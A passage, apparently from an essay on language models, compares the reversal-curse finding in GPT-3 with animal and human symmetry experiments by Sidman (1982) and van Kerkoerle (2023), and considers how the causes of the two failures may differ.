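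Experiments on symmetry are more relevant to the question. In 1982 the psychologist Murray Sidman and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys, baboons and children to choose one stimulus when they saw another, then tested whether they would also match the pair in the other direction. Children generally did, and the monkeys and baboons generally did not. Because the learner chooses from a set of options, the task is more like Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions than a request to produce a name. A monkey that doesn't reverse the match has made no logical mistake, since "When you see red, choose the vertical line" doesn't imply that one should choose red on seeing a vertical line. Children seem to assume that such pairings work both ways, which may be part of why they learn words easily.

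In 2023 Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues used brain imaging to test for the same thing without asking subjects to choose anything. People and macaques learned pairs of stimuli that always came in one order. Human brains then showed surprise at wrong pairs in both the learned and the reversed order, but the macaques' brains showed it only in the learned order. The likelihood test is a close counterpart, because a low probability for a word is the model's equivalent of surprise, and GPT-3 behaved like the macaques on that test.

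The causes may differ despite the resemblance. Macaques can't read a fact in a prompt and reverse it, as GPT-3 can, and they learn from far fewer examples. The human result also leaves open how people store facts. People would show surprise in both directions if they kept one record of each pair, or if their brains formed a second association in the other direction while learning the first. The experiments do show that people form the reverse link without being trained on it, which ordinary next-token training has not been shown to do for isolated facts.
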